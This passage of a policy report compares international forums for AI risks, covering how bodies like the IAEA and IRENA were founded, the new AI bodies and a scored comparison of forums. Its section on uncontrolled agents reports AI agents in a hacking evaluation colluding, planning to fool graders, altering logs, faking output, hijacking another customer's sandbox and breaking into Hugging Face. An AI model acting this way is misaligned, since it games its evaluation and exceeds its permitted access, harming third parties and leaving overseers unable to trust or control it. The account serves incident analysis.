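| Other serious crime, 1996 | Yes | Mostly | Unclear | Yes, mandate due to expire |
| Terrorist financing, 2001 | Banks yes, charities no | Partly | Unclear | Yes, mandate due to expire |
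| Weapons financing, 2012 | Yes, for named people and groups | Mostly | Unclear | Yes, mandate due to expire |
| Virtual assets, 2018–19 | No, crypto firms were new | No, many firms were offshore | General pledge only | Yearly updates, no end date |
| AI and deepfakes, 2025–26 | Yes | Mostly | None announced | Fraud work has dates to June 2028 |

The 1996 extension was sound, and so was the core of the 2012 one. The 2001 extension was sound for banks but became mandate creep when it reached charities, which weren't designed to screen for terrorists and mostly had no bank-style supervisors. Most countries also passed strong laws only in response to the new lists, nine years later.

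Virtual assets do worst on the test, yet leaving them alone would probably have been a mistake, because criminals would have had an easy way around every bank and no other forum had comparable rules. An extension that fails the first two conditions can still be worth making, but governments should expect to fund it as they would something new. In April 2019 ministers promised the Task Force the resources it needed but set aside no money specifically for crypto. Most of the cost fell on national supervisors anyway, and many were still struggling in 2026.

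Money is the hardest condition to check, because countries rarely report what they spend on each subject. An official can still ask before a vote who will do the new work and what they will stop doing. It is easier to see that the Task Force's mandate has had no expiry date since 2019. This lets the Task Force plan reviews that last six years, but members no longer have to renew the whole list of tasks. They could still give each new task its own end date.

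The deepfake work meets the first condition and largely meets the second. A rule on AI agents that make payments would probably meet both, provided it applied to banks and licensed payment firms. A proposal to have banks monitor the companies that train frontier models would fail the first, even if every member voted for it and paid for the staff.

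## What it takes to build a new body

When no existing forum can take on an AI risk without overreaching, governments may decide to set up a new body. They then need a sponsor, a founding text, a membership rule, a headquarters, money, staff and a first output, in roughly that order. Older bodies ran into trouble at each of these steps. The AI bodies that governments have founded since 2020 face the same steps, and some have not got past the early ones.

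### The sponsor

A sponsor is a government that proposes the body, drafts the first text and keeps pressing for it until enough others agree. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a powerful sponsor in the United States, whose president, Dwight Eisenhower, proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. According to the IAEA, he addressed developing countries specifically and presented nuclear technology as a means of progress for the whole world.

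The U.S. State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* describes two stages of talks after the speech, first between the United States and the Soviet Union alone and then with other countries. The Soviet Union at first wanted states to renounce the use of nuclear weapons before they founded any agency. The United States kept drafting with a group of friendly governments, and the Soviet Union later joined them. In October 1956 twelve countries, including both superpowers, India and Brazil, presented a joint draft.

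The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) went much longer without a government sponsor. Campaigners around Hermann Scheer, a German member of parliament, had called for such an agency since 1990, but a large conference in Bonn in 2004 led only to a policy network. Progress came when the German government, with Denmark and Spain, took up the idea and lobbied other governments. Germany held a preparatory conference in Berlin in April 2008, and 75 states signed the founding text in Bonn nine months later, on 26 January 2009.

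A government that sponsors a new body can also fail to win its own legislature's approval. In March 1948, 53 countries signed a charter for an International Trade Organization. The United States had done more than any other country to bring it about, but Congress never approved it, and in December 1950 the Truman administration stopped seeking approval. Most other governments had been waiting for the United States to ratify the charter, so the organisation never opened. Governments instead traded under a provisional tariff agreement until they founded the World Trade Organization in 1995.

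### The founding text

Eighty-two states spent more than a month on the atomic agency's statute at the UN in New York. All of them supported the final text, and 70 signed it on 26 October 1956. In *Atoms for Peace*, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) considered this unanimity remarkable for a subject so close to national security. One reason for it was that the agency would both spread civilian nuclear technology, as poorer countries wanted, and make sure that its help did not serve military purposes, as the countries that could supply reactors and fuel wanted.

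The negotiators could not have known which of these tasks would matter most. According to the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* project, only three states had nuclear weapons at the time, and "nonproliferation" was not yet a policy term. The statute is still the agency's legal foundation, and states had amended it only three times by 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017). This is some evidence that an early text need not lock in early mistakes, but it is not conclusive, because the agency's inspectors still needed a separate agreement from each state before they could look for undeclared sites.

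Founders also have to decide how many countries must ratify the text before it takes effect, and which ones. The IAEA statute required eighteen ratifications, including at least three from among the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. Small states therefore could not start the agency on their own, and none of those five could block it alone. The statute took effect on 29 July 1957, nine months after the conference approved it and three years and seven months after Eisenhower's speech. By then 26 countries had ratified it.

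Anyone drafting an AI treaty would face a harder version of this choice. The United States and China have most of the computing power, so requiring both to ratify would let either one keep the treaty from taking effect, while requiring neither could produce a body with little to supervise.

### The membership rule

Renewable energy shows what a new body can gain from a different membership rule. Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency in 1974, after the first oil crisis, to manage emergency supplies. Its critics, including many in the German government, thought that it favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power and kept underestimating wind and solar. Changing the agency's position on renewables from inside would still have left out most of the countries that needed cheap renewable power, because only OECD members may join and importing members must hold oil stocks worth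 90 days of net imports.

IRENA is open to any member of the United Nations. Members aim for consensus, but a decision can pass if no more than two of them object, which is a looser rule than Wassenaar's. IRENA now has about 170 members, more than five times as many as the older agency. China joined in 2014. The United States was an early member, but the Trump administration announced in January 2026 that the country would withdraw.

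Open membership also limits what IRENA can do. It can publish costs, advise governments and train officials, but it cannot require a member to build anything. A stricter body would probably not have attracted so many members so quickly. The two energy agencies have learned to work together, and signed a partnership agreement in 2012.

An open membership rule can also fail to bring in the state that matters most. When governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, the government in Taipei held China's seat at the UN. Beijing tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 but did not join the agency until 1984.

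### The seat

Where a new body has its headquarters affects who will work there, though governments tend to treat the choice as a matter of prestige. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) gives the example of the Caribbean Community, a trade organisation. Its founders put the secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, to acknowledge the role of the country's prime minister. Guyana was then about as well off as its neighbours, but by the 2010s it was the second-poorest country in the Western Hemisphere and its capital had a high rate of violent crime. A review that the organisation commissioned found that the secretariat had once recruited the best people in the region but now had trouble filling senior posts, and that younger staff left as soon as the job had improved their CVs.

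Founders can't do much about this, since nobody in Georgetown foresaw the decline, and Gray wrote before Guyana became rich from offshore oil. They can at least ask whether subject experts would want to live in the city. This is a serious question for an AI body, because people who can test a frontier model have well-paid job offers in a handful of places.

A rich country can also buy the right to host a new body's headquarters. In June 2009, Abu Dhabi, Bonn and Vienna competed to host the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The United Arab Emirates offered to pay for the headquarters and to lend developing countries $350 million for projects over several years. Abu Dhabi got the headquarters, Bonn a centre for innovation and technology, and Vienna a liaison office. Some members found it odd to put a renewable energy agency in an oil state, but the compromise gave all three hosts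 a reason to keep supporting it.

### Money, staff and a first output

Between signing and ratification, a new body has to run on voluntary contributions. IRENA had an interim director and a work programme by the middle of 2009, but members owed it no money until its statute entered into force in July 2010. The interim director resigned that October with the agency short of money. Its assembly first met in April 2011 and elected a permanent director, Adnan Amin of Kenya. In 2012, more than three years after the signing, the agency began publishing its studies of the cost of renewable power, now its best-known work.

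Eisenhower imagined the atomic agency as a kind of bank, to which the nuclear powers would contribute uranium for peaceful use elsewhere. But the United States and the Soviet Union preferred to supply reactors and fuel to their partners directly, on their own terms, and few countries asked the agency for uranium, though Japan requested three tonnes in 1959. The agency adopted its first inspection rules in 1961, and inspections became its most important work. Its broad statute left room for this, whereas a body founded only to run a uranium bank might have closed.

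### The Financial Stability Board

Governments can also create a body to coordinate the forums they already have. The G20's leaders did this in London in April 2009, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They could act so quickly because they started from the Financial Stability Forum, a small group that the G7 had set up in 1999. They renamed it the Financial Stability Board, strengthened its mandate and added members. The board now includes finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors from 24 countries and the European Union. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the bodies that write standards for banks, insurers and securities markets also have seats.

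The Board skipped several of the steps that delayed IRENA. It has no treaty, so no parliament had to ratify one. The Bank for International Settlements, an older organisation owned by central banks, houses and pays for the Board's few dozen staff in Basel, many of whom are on loan from national authorities.

Its work on very large banks shows how the arrangement divides a task that none of the organisations involved had the power to complete alone. The Basel Committee, which writes the standards for banks, designed a method for scoring each bank by its size, its links to other banks and how hard it would be to replace. In November 2011 the Board used the method to publish a list of 29 banks whose failure could endanger the whole system. National supervisors then required the banks on the list to hold more capital.

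The Board has handled AI in a similar way. In November 2024 it described how AI could make the financial system more fragile, for instance if banks came to depend on the same few suppliers or traded alike because they used similar models. In October 2025 it looked at how supervisors could monitor the use of AI, and in 2026 it turned to practices for AI in finance. None of this binds anyone until the standard-setters or national supervisors adopt it, but they are the Board's own members, and banks already have to answer to them.

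A coordinating board for AI as a whole, modeled on the Financial Stability Board, could stop ten forums from asking for ten different incident reports. But the Financial Stability Board succeeds because it has strong regulators to coordinate, and hardly any such regulators oversee the training of frontier models. The Financial Stability Board also has a narrow membership, and most countries follow its decisions without a vote on them.

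### How many organisations last

Governments founded 561 international organisations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them (22%) lasted less than ten. These figures include only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets.

An organisation can end without failing. Successors replaced 61 of the 218 that ended, and another 40 merged with or joined other organisations, so at least part of the work continued in almost half of the cases. Members formally dissolved 58 others. Another 48 faded away, with no meeting or other sign of activity for ten years.

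The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds in *What Kills International Organizations?* that external shocks are a leading reason international organisations end. The number ending rose steeply around the two world wars and again after the Cold War. Organisations open to all countries survived better than regional ones, and those with many members better than those with few. Some of this is probably reverse causation, since governments join bodies that work and leave those that don't. Technical and scientific organisations were less likely to end than others, and when they did, a replacement with similar tasks often followed. Security organisations more often closed without a replacement.

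Many organisations stop achieving anything but never close. Gray calls these "zombies". Her study covers 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all meant to promote free trade among their members. She rated each organisation every year. Those that were missing from the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, or listed there as inactive, counted as dead. For the rest, she used a standard economic model to predict how much the members would trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and factors such as a common language. An organisation counted as alive if its members traded at least as much as predicted, and as a zombie if they traded less.

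About 52% of the organizations were classed as alive, nearly 38% as zombies and about 10% as dead. The Arab Maghreb Union, which five North African states founded around the end of the 1980s, has been both active and dormant. It stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the presidency, and did not meet in full again until 2012.

The trade test is rough because members may trade little for reasons no secretariat could fix, such as bad roads or a war. It also misses organisations that succeed at something else. The Economic Community of West African States never did much for trade, but it turned to security in 1990 and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. So 38% may be too high, and a similar count of security or scientific bodies could give a quite different result.

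Gray argues that organisations survive because they have good staff and let them carry out policy without asking the members each time. Her data support this, although the link could be partly due to talented people avoiding organisations that are already failing. She also expects organisations to do worse when many similar ones compete for the same people. That is a bad sign for AI bodies, since the experts they need are already scarce.

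### The AI bodies so far

Governments have founded at least five international arrangements for AI since 2020. Only China's World AI Cooperation Organization could meet the definition used for the count of 561, and only once it has a working secretariat and a budget. The others are informal, belong to a larger organisation or have just two members, so the survival figures are only a loose guide to their chances of survival.

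| Body | Who belongs | Money and staff | Output by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI, 2020 | 15 founders, 44 members after the 2024 merger | OECD secretariat, plus expert centres that host governments fund | Expert reports and small projects |
| Network of AI institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at the launch | Each institute pays its own way | Joint tests of AI models |
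| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the Dialogue | UN staff, mostly within existing resources | Panel's first findings; one Dialogue |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | At least 36 signatories | No budget in the signing announcement | Founding agreement |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Two governments | Unclear who staffs it | Agreement in principle |

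#### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI in 2018, originally as a scientific panel. The United States stayed out at first because it feared the group would slow down American companies. It joined in May 2020, partly to offer an alternative to China's approach, and the partnership started the next month with fifteen members. New members had to support the OECD's principles on AI. China has never joined.

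The partnership had a sponsor, a seat, staff and a first output within about a year of its launch. Its experts wrote reports on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, but few people outside the partnership needed them. The OECD, which hosted the partnership's secretariat, had its own AI experts in the same city and its own reports, so governments were paying for two overlapping efforts.

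In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the members merged the partnership with the OECD's AI work. All 38 OECD countries became members, on an equal footing with six others, including India, Brazil and Singapore. The six gained a say in the OECD's AI work without belonging to the OECD. The merger also suggests that officials should examine closely any proposal for a new body to study AI in general, because an existing organisation may absorb it within a few years.

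#### The network of testing institutes

The network of AI safety institutes had a narrower purpose. Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, a year after Britain and the United States had founded the first institutes. Unlike nearly every other forum in AI governance, it is made up of offices whose staff test models. It has no treaty or headquarters.

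For the first joint test, several institutes ran the same questions on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in set-up could change the results. Comparisons like this are necessary because a government can't rely on another country's test until it knows that its own experts would have got a similar answer. By July 2025 the institutes were testing, in several languages, whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or could help with fraud and cyberattacks. No existing forum could have done this work, because the OECD had no testers and the standards bodies had no access to the models.

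Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network followed in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name leaves out the word "safety", which had become politically awkward in Washington, and describes what the members' technical staff were already doing. The work probably survived the change of American government because it was so technical and because each institute had its own budget, which no other member could cut.

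Its membership also has the usual gaps. China is not a member, Kenya was the only African founder, and most countries have no institute that could take part.

#### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue in August 2025 with one resolution, adopted without a vote. Creating a body inside an existing organisation skips several founding steps. The Assembly already had members, a headquarters and voting rules, and no state had to ratify anything.

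Appointing the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, was more contentious. The United States voted against the appointments when the Assembly made them in early 2026. Resources are also limited, because the Secretary-General has to support both bodies mostly with staff and money the UN already has.

Still, the panel published estimates within months, including some on computing power and the speed of AI agents. Other scientists had already done similar work for the International AI Safety Report, which Britain launched after its 2023 summit. That report had about a hundred expert contributors and first appeared in full in January 2025. But only about thirty governments backed it, whereas every UN member had a vote on the panel. That makes it harder for a government to dismiss the panel's findings as the view of a few rich countries. For countries that joined an AI discussion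 for the first time at the July Dialogue, the value of the new bodies was the chance to take part. Neither body can test a model or order a company to do anything.

#### China's organisation

China has moved faster than any recent sponsor of a formal organisation. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported that the government presented the idea at a Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025 and already had Shanghai in mind for the headquarters. The signing followed on 16 July 2026, less than a year later. The agency Eisenhower proposed took almost three years to reach the same stage.

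According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the World AI Cooperation Organization is independent, follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to promote cooperation and global governance on AI. Ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia signed, as did a senior Russian official, and António Guterres attended. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and African states among the founders. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed in Beijing two weeks later, according to a notice from Fudan University (2026), bringing the total to 36 countries.

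*WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) reports that 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives to the conference where the agreement was offered for signature. Most did not sign, and none of the signatories named by the Chinese ministry or in press reports belongs to the G7. Governments that already trust Beijing joined quickly, while those that distrust it stayed out, as they probably would have stayed out of any forum led by China. So far the organisation has done more to deepen an existing division than to reduce it.

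The membership is less uniform than that suggests. Brazil and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, so they evidently don't see the two as rivals. Many signatories have no sizeable AI company and want computing power, training and cheap models, all of which China can supply. If the organisation delivers them, which neither the G7 nor the UN has managed to do, more countries may sign for that reason alone.

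The founding agreement still needs ratifications, and the ministry's announcement doesn't give the number required, a date, a budget or a voting rule. Money is unlikely to be a problem while China pays, but a secretariat that depends on one government will find it difficult to show the independence that the agreement promises. Gray thinks independence is half of what keeps an organisation alive. A cautious government could wait for the first budget, and for the names and nationalities of the senior staff, before deciding what kind of body this is.

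#### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The smallest of the new arrangements, between the United States and China, covers most of the world's AI computing power. Before it, no forum had brought the two countries together on AI incidents without dozens of other governments taking part.

The dialogue between China and the United States on AI began with their leaders. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September produced commitments to a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Associated Press report in Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up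 a new AI safety* (2026), adds that the two militaries agreed on a separate memorandum about crisis communications at the same meeting.

The US and Chinese governments could not agree on a name for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", because Trump dislikes the term AI. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as a comparison in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but an official in Beijing who reads "superintelligence" literally could conclude that the channel is for systems that don't exist yet.

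The definition of an incident is the most important part. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese company, officials in Beijing would have seen a large, skilful intrusion from American servers and might well have taken it for an American government operation. A warning through the channel within an hour could prevent a serious mistake. For that to happen, OpenAI would have to tell somebody in Washington who knows that the event meets the threshold and has the authority to call Beijing without waiting for the White House. Somebody in Beijing would then have to answer and believe the warning.

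Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for raising alarms, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed on basic safety rules on 19 November and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

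Washington and Moscow were much more specific when they set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Their memorandum named the equipment, the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link. The line opened ten weeks later, and operators at both ends have sent each other test messages ever since.

American officials have had less success with lines to Beijing. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, they spent hours trying to find anyone who would take their calls. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases the two sides had a way to get in touch, but the Chinese side did not want to use it then.

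Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw a more hopeful lesson from a 1998 agreement under which the US and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They find that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit in practice. Even so, Beijing called off the talks in 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed only in 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* puts more weight on the agencies behind the leaders. Each country needs offices that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, and in the United States the heads of those offices change with the president.

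A bilateral channel has no secretariat to remind the two governments that it exists. They could make up for this with little effort by naming a duty officer on each side, agreeing on a few examples of events that warrant using the channel, and sending a test message every week.

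## Three AI risks compared across forums

Officials can apply the same tests to one forum at a time, but the tests are more useful for comparing several forums for the same risk. The best choice of forum can vary considerably across three risks: criminals who use AI agents to break into networks, AI models that help someone make a biological weapon, and AI agents that act outside their developer's control. For each risk, the options are two existing arrangements and a possible new body.

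Each forum gets 0 to 3 points on each of the four tests. The membership score depends on how many of the states that must act are members, with 0 for under 30%, 1 for 30% to 60%, 2 for 60% to 90% and 3 for more. Where the companies that train frontier models have to act, states are weighted by their share of AI computing power. The speed score depends on how long people outside the forum would probably wait to notice a change, with 0 for over two years, 1 for one to two years, 2 for less than a year and 3 for weeks. A forum gets 0 for expertise if it has no technical staff on the problem and 3 if its members already do the work. It gets 0 for room in the mandate if its members would probably reject the subject and 3 if they have accepted both the subject and the powers needed to address it.

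The scores are the author's judgement, and another official could reasonably change many of them by a point. The author scored new bodies as if the necessary governments had agreed to found them, and counted time from that decision.

### Criminals who use AI agents to break into networks

One risk is that a gang buys stolen access to an AI model and has an agent target a list of companies until it finds a way into one. Governments can limit the damage by warning each other quickly and by shutting down the servers and accounts the gang uses. The victims and servers could be in any country, so coverage for this risk means the share of the 193 UN members that belong to a forum.

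The Counter Ransomware Initiative has 76 members, some of them organisations, so its coverage is at most 39% and it gets 1 for membership. Its active membership is smaller. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore counted 60 countries, international organisations and companies at the 2025 summit, when the initiative had 74 members. It gets 2 for expertise because the police and cyber agencies involved know how intrusions work, though it has no AI testers of its own. It also gets 2 for speed because members could start sending warnings through their existing contact lists within months. It gets 3 for mandate because its members promised in 2025 to counter the "enablers" of the ransomware business, a word broad enough to cover someone who resells stolen access to an AI model.

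The other candidate is the UN's Global Mechanism on information security, where every UN member can discuss how states should behave in cyberspace. It held its first full meeting on 20–24 July 2026. According to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), delegates described AI as a force multiplier that finds weaknesses automatically and lets less skilled attackers take part. Some also asked the mechanism not to duplicate the UN's other work on AI. It therefore gets 3 for membership and 2 for its mandate.

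The mechanism gets only 1 for expertise because some states have objected to accrediting outside experts. It also gets 1 for speed because it meets in full once a year, and in mid-November the chair was still sending out questions to prepare the group that will discuss emerging threats.

A new warning centre, run by a dozen governments together with AI developers, would cover about 6% of states and score 0 for membership. It could recruit good people (2) and would have whatever mandate its founders gave it (3), but it would need at least a year to build the contacts that the ransomware coalition already has (1).

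### AI help in making biological weapons

A model's developer can test before release whether the model would help a novice make a pathogen. Suppliers of the materials can also refuse suspicious orders, but they are spread over many countries, so the scores focus on developers.

The Biological Weapons Convention gets 3 for membership because nearly every state belongs to it. Its subject also fits. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures under the treaty must cover the full range of threats, including those that AI makes possible. But the treaty gives nobody power over model developers, so it gets 2 for mandate. It gets 1 for expertise because it has a four-person support unit and offers of help from science academies. It gets 0 for speed because any new scientific mechanism has to wait for the 2027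 review conference and then start work.

The Australia Group scores 2 for membership because it includes the United States but not China, so its members have at least 75% of the computing power. It also scores 2 for expertise because it has licensing and biology experts. It scores 2 for its mandate because its lists already include software for one kind of laboratory machine and could naturally be extended to dangerous AI tools, though not to a model's answers to individual users. It scores 1 for speed because it updates its lists slowly.

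The new body here would be a joint testing group, in which the United States, Britain and a few other governments let biologists and AI testers examine unreleased models together. There is a national precedent in the United States, where, according to Asia Society, the national laboratories and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024.

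An international version would require governments to share knowledge they now keep from one another, which would probably take more than two years to arrange. The joint group gets 2 for membership, 2 for expertise, 0 for speed and 3 for its mandate.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a different first step to the Security Council in September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he suggested narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans developing such weapons by any means, so another ban would add little without a way to check the models. Amodei also asked for evaluation and verification systems, which are much harder to agree on.

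### AI agents outside their developer's control

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that measures how well AI models can attack software. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to keep the agents apart. But they all fetched software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another's activity.

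METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents first gained administrator rights over the store on 26 June, by which time they were already leaving messages there. On 4 July they used it so heavily that it failed. OpenAI paused several evaluations and moved to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. It allowed experiments to resume on 7 July.

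It then launched tens of thousands of agents. An estimated 30–40% of the ExploitGym programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task. On the evening of 8 July, one of them found that it could create folders in the store and used a folder's name to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents soon worked out how the exercise generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags.

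Hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool a grader that did not exist. One agent with a large computing budget gave out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others tried to alter the logs. Several ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the others useful information. In about 7% of the records that METR examined, agents had faked the output of a command, though only in small tests.

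#### The attack on Hugging Face

Some agents then looked for clues outside OpenAI. On 9 July they took over a sandbox that another customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, which gave them easier access to the internet. The next morning, one found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts exposed online. The agents were looking for records of earlier exercises on Hugging Face that would show how the grading worked.

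Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server return unrelated data. By about 16:00 UTC, another agent was running its own code on the company's servers. Agents then spread through the company's systems and shared private database records and code on their message board. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% quickly joined the attack. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

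The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group. A few stayed out. Readers' comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the copy of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, quote one of these, which had identified the activity as malicious.

The attack had weakened greatly before anyone is known to have intervened. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents compromised more of its systems over the following days.

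#### The investigation

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, agreed the seven questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. The review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes.

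The researchers began with the records of about 285 agents. They didn't receive a nearly complete set of about 1,200 until their third visit, and they substantially revised their findings after each return visit. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. METR found no specific case in which these agents lied about the evidence but couldn't rule it out.

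OpenAI was more open than the law required, and METR praised its cooperation. But the independent account did not come out until 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack, and it did not assess whether the company's fixes would work.

#### The candidates

Only developers hold the records of such an incident, so coverage again depends on computing power. The network of AI testing institutes gets 2 for membership because it includes the United States but not China, and 3 for expertise because its staff's job is to test AI agents. It gets 0 for room in the mandate because its members agreed to compare measurements, not to investigate one another's companies. Asking them to do so could start a quarrel that their technical focus has so far avoided. The network gets 1 for speed because each government would first have to give its institute new rights.

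The incident channel between Washington and Beijing gets 3 for covering about 90% of the computing power. It is meant for AI incidents but only lets two governments talk, so it gets 2 for mandate. China's one-page announcement gave few details, as Wu (2026) noted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, and neither side has said which technical staff would answer a call, so the channel gets 0 for expertise. It gets 1 for speed because it could allow a quick response, but an earlier channel between the two governments failed. They held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, which collapsed after the change of American president. Asia Society attributes the collapse mainly to the choice of generalist diplomats over people with technical knowledge and authority.

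A new incident investigator, with staff on loan from the testing institutes, would score 2 for membership if the United States joined, 2 for expertise, 1 for speed and 3 for mandate.

### The scores and the weights

| Risk | Candidate | Membership | Expertise | Speed | Room in mandate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal break-ins | Counter Ransomware Initiative | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | **8** |
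| | UN Global Mechanism | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| | New warning centre | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| | Australia Group | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | **7** |
| | New joint testing group | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | **7** |
| Uncontrolled agents | Network of AI institutes | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| | US–China incident channel | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| | New incident investigator | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | **8** |

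When all tests have equal weight, an existing forum scores higher for break-ins, a new body scores higher for uncontrolled agents, and the two tie for biological weapons. Equal weighting is also a choice, so the next table doubles the weight of each test in turn.

| Test that counts double | Criminal break-ins | Biological weapons | Uncontrolled agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | UN Global Mechanism (10) | All three tie (9) | New investigator (10) |
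| Expertise | Counter Ransomware Initiative (10) | Australia Group and new group tie (9) | New investigator (10) |
| Speed | Counter Ransomware Initiative (10) | Australia Group (8) | New investigator (9) |
| Room in mandate | Counter Ransomware Initiative (11) | New group (10) | New investigator (11) |

For break-ins, the UN mechanism scores higher than the ransomware coalition only if membership counts more than one and a half times as much as each of the other tests. A new warning centre never scores highest. An official can therefore be fairly confident about using an existing forum, but less confident about which one.

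For biological risk, the Australia Group and the new group are nearly tied. The Australia Group is faster and the new group has the better mandate, so the choice depends on which matters more. The treaty ranks first only if membership matters more than expertise and speed combined. The Australia Group already exists, so it makes sense to start there. Members with AI institutes could bring their test results to its meetings, and after the treaty's 2027 review conference governments could decide whether to create a joint testing group.

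The new investigator still scores highest if any one test is counted double, but its lead depends on the mandate column, where every new body gets 3 because its founders write its mandate. Without that column, the network of institutes would outscore the investigator by 6 points to 5. The institutes therefore mostly lack the right to investigate, since many of the people who could do it already work there.

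Changing one score by a single point can affect the result as much as changing the weights. If the ransomware coalition scored 1 for speed, which its silent summit in October might justify, it would tie with the UN mechanism.

### What the scores leave out

Adding the scores can hide a complete failure on one test behind a high score on another. Of the three candidates for handling uncontrolled agents, the US–China channel has the best coverage, but that doesn't help if nobody who answers the call understands the incident.

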